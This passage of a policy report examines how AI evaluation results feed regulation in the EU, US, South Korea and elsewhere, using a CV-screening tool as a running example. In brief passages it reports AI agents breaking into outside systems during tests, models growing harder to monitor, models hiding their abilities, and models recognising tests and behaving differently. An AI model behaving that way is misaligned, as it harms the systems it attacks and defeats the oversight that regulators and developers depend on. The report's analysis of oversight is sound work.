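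Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The one critic the story quotes by name, Caroline Siegel Singh, co-wrote the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a clearinghouse, so she has an alternative to promote. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to the president's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

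If the centre keeps its findings private, agencies may still benefit from them, but buyers and outside researchers can't. Congress could protect publication by requiring the centre to release every completed evaluation after a fixed period, with redactions only for listed reasons. The Federation's clearinghouse would need the same protection, because it too would be under federal oversight. The Federation's proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

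### What a tester needs besides access

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how the access that companies have promised can lead to useful results. An evaluator with a desk and a staff pass can look at a great deal without establishing anything. Access becomes useful when the evaluator has a specific claim to check and a test that could disprove it.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers three questions: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates their use. Anthropic claimed very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer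 as a "no". METR had also received non-public material, but that couldn't fix the survey's flaws. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

Evaluators also need to look at the right stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the first warning signs, two months before the attack, supports it.

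A short testing period limits what even a skilled team can conclude. METR had ten business days of access for capability tests when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and it used five tasks. It said it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds or whether the model was aligned.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators guard their unpublished test sets just as developers guard their systems, so an evaluation arrangement has to protect both.

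For the CV tool, the tester should first write down the claim, such as that hidden text changes the shortlist in fewer than 1% of cases. The tester then needs to draw a random sample from all past applications instead of accepting the provider's selection, run the release that employers use, and have enough time to repeat surprising results. The contract should let the tester publish the result, the number of tests and a list of anything the provider removed.

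## Using evaluation results in regulation

A regulator can act on a test result only where a law gives that result legal effect, and most laws that do this for AI are very new or don't apply yet. The table shows the legal consequences a result could have in early December 2026.

| Trigger | Where it exists | Not yet in force, or only in bills |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Medical software in the US; public chatbots in China | EU high-risk systems (from December 2027); advanced models in the US (bill only) |
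| Duty to add safeguards | General-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU; the largest models in South Korea | EU high-risk systems (from December 2027) |
| Report to an authority | The same models in the EU and South Korea | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
| Investigation | The EU's AI Office; South Korea's science ministry | A US federal regulator for frontier models (bills only) |
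| Block or recall | Self-driving cars in the US; general-purpose models in the EU, though the Commission hasn't used this power | Frontier models in the US (bills only) |
| Purchasing decision | Public bodies in South Korea; employers in New York City | |
| Evidence in court | Employment cases in California | EU product liability cases (products sold after 9 December 2026) |

### Permission to sell

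Medicine has the most established system for using test results in regulation. An American company that sells diagnostic software normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, and test results are central to its application. In April 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis tool from the company Prenosis. Epic's original sepsis model had reached hundreds of hospitals without such a review, so whether software is reviewed depends largely on whether the law treats it as a medical device.

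China sets a pass mark for chatbots. Before offering one to the public, a company must assess it and file the results with the authorities. Under the national standard, at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

No American law makes the release of a frontier model depend on a test. In May 2026 several developers agreed voluntarily to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models, and a presidential order in June formalised the opportunity for review before release, according to EY. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval a legal requirement, but it is only a bill.

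In the EU, a red-team result can already help to show that a product is illegal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans some systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems built for that purpose and any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". If a tester repeatedly gets such images with ordinary prompts, that is evidence that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. Testing the safeguards provides evidence of whether they are adequate. The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate, so companies and courts will have to work out what "adequate" means.

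### The CV tool's route to the European market

The maker of the CV tool will in effect approve its own product for sale. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the steps, starting with risk management. Under Article 9, the company identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then reduces those risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

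Before the sale, the company must also test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose it decides in advance that women's versions of the CVs must reach the top five at least 0.95 times as often as the men's. The 0.85 ratio in the name-swap test would then fail, and the company would have to change the tool or record why it relaxed the threshold. But nobody outside the company has to approve the 0.95 threshold.

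Some bias tests need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU law normally protects. A new Article 4a lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data won't do. It extends this permission to employers who use the tools. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to it. These rules protect applicants, but on a strict reading they would also deny an outside tester the data needed to check the company's result.

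The results go into a technical file with the metrics, any potentially discriminatory effects, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to provide. The company keeps the file for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. Applicants and buyers have no general right to see it.

The company next carries out the conformity assessment, which for a hiring tool is the internal check described earlier, done without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

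After the sale, the company has to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs. The Commission must publish guidance on this, including an optional template, by 2 September 2027. A substantial change to the tool requires a new conformity assessment.

It may take a complaint before anyone outside the company examines the tool. A national equality body can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority and, if that doesn't settle the matter, ask the authority to organise a technical test. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a small company the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000.

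A national authority would normally supervise a hiring tool. But if the company that developed a general-purpose model sold its own hiring tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. A national authority could ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have four months to say whether it intended to.

Public employers, and private ones that provide public services, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, those employers must use it and send the results to the authority.

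### Why the dates moved

None of these steps is compulsory for the CV tool yet. The amendments moved the compliance date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they delayed it by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's timeline. In the amendments' recitals, legislators also blamed the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. They argued that keeping the original date would have added costs that outweighed the benefits.

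That argument has some merit, because without standards each provider would have had to invent its own metrics and thresholds, and 27 countries might have judged them differently. A small company would have paid lawyers to guess what an authority would accept before that authority had been set up. Providers of biometric systems would have been worse off, because without harmonised standards they need a notified body to assess their systems, and few were available.

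On the other hand, the Act has never required providers to follow the standards. They can meet its requirements in other ways and explain how. In the earlier invented example, a widely used CV tool wrongly rejected 2,000 people a year. If the Act would have prevented those rejections, a 16-month delay means about 2,700 people miss an interview. Some of the companies whose experts write the standards also benefit when the rules start later, so the delay rewards them for being late.

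In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite objection, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the amendments delayed the requirements without fixing this. If she is right, providers will face the same burden in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026.

The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late. Legislators told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but they had previously expected the standards to be ready in time too. It would have been better to postpone only the duties that depend on standards. A company doesn't need a harmonised standard to keep signed test reports or compare results for men and women.

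The transitional rules further weaken the new deadline. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could stay on the market without any of the tests above, while an identical one launched a month later would need all of them. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. Providers that build tools on another company's language model will probably find it harder to use the exemption, because those models change often.

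### Duties to add safeguards and report

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and keep the AI Office informed, but they don't need approval before release. Most of the detail on these duties is in the voluntary code of practice.

Suppose a company that has signed the code is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws. It first defines tiers of cyber risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decides which tier would be unacceptable. It then evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art, such as simulated attacks, red-teaming or trials of how much the model helps people. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter sets three standards for this work:

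- **Internal validity:** the result is sound within the test. The sample is large enough, the test items weren't in the training data, and testers repeat the runs under varied conditions and read the transcripts.
- **External validity:** the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The company documents how the test environment differs from real conditions.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

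These are the right things to ask for, but the appendix gives no numbers for them. One company could run 40 tasks and another 4,000, and both could call their samples "large enough".

The appendix also requires elicitation that matches what likely attackers could manage and reduces the risk of a model hiding its abilities. The elicitation method can determine whether a model stays within the company's limit. Suppose that limit is success in 20% of the simulated attacks, and the model succeeds in 14% with basic prompts but 22% with better tools and more attempts. The company has to use the 22% figure. It must also leave a safety margin, so even 19% might be too high.

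If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and evaluate the model again, or restrict or withhold it. Signatories must normally use qualified outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. By the time they release the model, they should have given the AI Office a report with the results and their reasons for going ahead.

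Someone at the company also has to act on the results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the four responsibilities that signatories must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Clear ownership might have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue after a security tool raised an alert.

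Companies that don't sign the code must still show the AI Office another adequate way of complying.

In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers. The first is internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

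Under deadlines added later, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit.

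Each company will also write its own minimum standards. Two companies could have quite different standards in place on 31 January, and the auditors will presumably check each company against what it wrote. This is still better than no outside check, and the accord's text allows the measures to become law eventually.

State law adds some legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the state can't block the model. Because developers also decide how strict their frameworks are, a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one.

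South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and combines the two European approaches. For "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loan decisions, it requires providers to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Separately, developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the European threshold but below the Korean one.

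The Korean penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a large developer.

Australia has no comparable law in force. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and conformity assessment, but stepped back from them in December 2025. In November 2026, Information Age reported that the government was planning tougher rules (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Until parliament passes them, an evaluation result has no special legal effect, though ordinary consumer, privacy and discrimination law still applies.

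### Investigations

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and if these aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to add safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

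So far the AI Office has used the first of these powers. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into outside systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

In November, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which worries EU officials, according to Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026). These questions are useful to a regulator because a company's published evaluation gives little evidence of whether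 its staff changed anything afterwards.

A formal investigation may be next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from the *development* of a model. If the exemption applied, the AI Office could do little about the testing stage, where these incidents arose. Applying Article 55 instead would open companies' internal test procedures to inspection,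 which seems closer to the purpose of a rule that mentions development.

The AI Office also needs people who can check what it receives. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a contract with the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and with LNE, France's national testing laboratory. Capgemini will model new cyber threats, build evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments on demand. The contract covers only cyber risk, one of the four risks in the code.

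Without such capacity, the rules depend largely on what providers say about themselves. Researchers, two members of the European Parliament and others have therefore asked the EU, in an open letter to its leaders that Uuk summarises, to verify companies' claims about computing power and evaluation results and to use the full range of its powers. Legislators have accepted part of the argument. The July amendments call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise at the AI Office, but leave funding to the normal budget process.

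### Blocks and recalls

Product regulators have long been able to take unsafe goods off the market. In December 2025 the self-driving taxi company Waymo recalled its software after vehicles drove past stopped school buses. A software recall usually means an update, so the company can repair the whole fleet quickly, and the recall gives the regulator a record of the fault.

A recall would work less well for some general-purpose models. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights, other people have copies that nobody can retrieve. Most of the benefit of evaluating an open model therefore comes from doing it before release.

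In the United States, a federal power to block dangerous frontier models exists only in proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: the MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which could make it hard for the regulator to explain why a particular evaluation result justified blocking a model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

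### Purchasing decisions

A government can also use test results when it buys AI. South Korean public bodies that want high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been through verification or certification. Providers only have to make an effort to get certified, so public contracts may encourage testing more than this duty does. In the United States, a 2025 White House memorandum required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and to stop using systems that didn't meet the minimum practices by April 2026.

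New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private employers as well. Since July 2023, they may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool that shortlisted women half as often as men could satisfy it. The published figure might still lead the employer to choose another tool, and it would be useful to anyone suing under discrimination law.

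Publishing audit results only works if employers admit that the law covers them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use the tools it covers, and employers have a lot of discretion to decide that a tool isn't influential enough to count. An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to decide that its tool doesn't count.

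### Evidence in court

Test results can matter in court even where no AI law requires testing. Under California employment regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded.

Companies sometimes avoid testing because a bad result could be used against them, just as doctors hesitate to report incidents when lawyers might obtain the reports. Companies have less reason to avoid testing if a lack of testing also counts against them. But an employer that finds a ratio of 0.85 and does nothing may be in a worse legal position than one that never tested, so testing makes legal sense only for employers who intend to act on the results.

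A new EU product liability directive covers software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules. A patient harmed by a faulty sepsis tool could use the disclosure rule to get the hospital's or the supplier's test results. A rejected job applicant probably couldn't, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or lost income alone.

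Frontier developers also face lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's own technical report describes warning signs in May and June, which would be natural evidence on whether the company could have foreseen the attack.

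### What goes wrong

All of these legal effects depend on the test being informative, and laws tend to give a pass more weight than it deserves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how this could happen under the White House accord. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers would then read as an endorsement of the whole system. The accord also doesn't define which evaluators count as qualified or independent. Desai's firm sells audits, so she gains from stricter rules on auditors, but the risk she describes is real.

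Since a reproducible failure is stronger evidence than a pass, laws could let a failure trigger action on its own and limit what a pass allows. A pass for the CV tool might cover only one release, in the languages and file formats tested, for a fixed period. Authorities should also be able to run their own tests on a product that has passed.

A pass is even weaker evidence when the tested company chooses the test. The maker of the CV tool chooses its own metrics and limits, signatories to the EU code define their own tiers of unacceptable risk, and American companies will write their own minimum standards. This is practical because companies know their systems best and regulators have few specialists. But a regulator can reduce the problem with little effort by choosing a small part of the test itself and not announcing it in advance. If a company reports a failure rate of 1% and the regulator's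 300 unannounced cases produce 15 failures, or 5%, the company's test was probably too easy.

Any published threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A developer could stop training slightly below 10^25 operations, or copy the abilities of a larger model into a smaller one. The Commission can limit such gaming by designating a model below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed the model.

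A strict legal limit can fail if companies can predict how it will be tested. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU later added tests on real roads. Language models may recognise tests without being programmed to, so regulators have even more reason to include realistic tests that companies can't prepare for.

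A rule that names a particular test creates a different problem, because passing the test has the same legal effect even after the test is outdated. The Commission cites a specific edition of a harmonised standard, and a product that meets this edition keeps its presumption of conformity until the Commission changes or withdraws the reference. Attackers could learn a new way to hide text in CVs within a week, and tools that fail against it would still be presumed to meet the law.

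Legislators could require companies to resist current attacks without naming a test, but then a small company wouldn't know what it had to do. A more workable rule would name the test and give each edition an expiry date, after which a pass would no longer count unless the drafters had confirmed or updated that edition. Companies would still have a clear target, and old results would no longer stay valid just because the drafters were slow to act.
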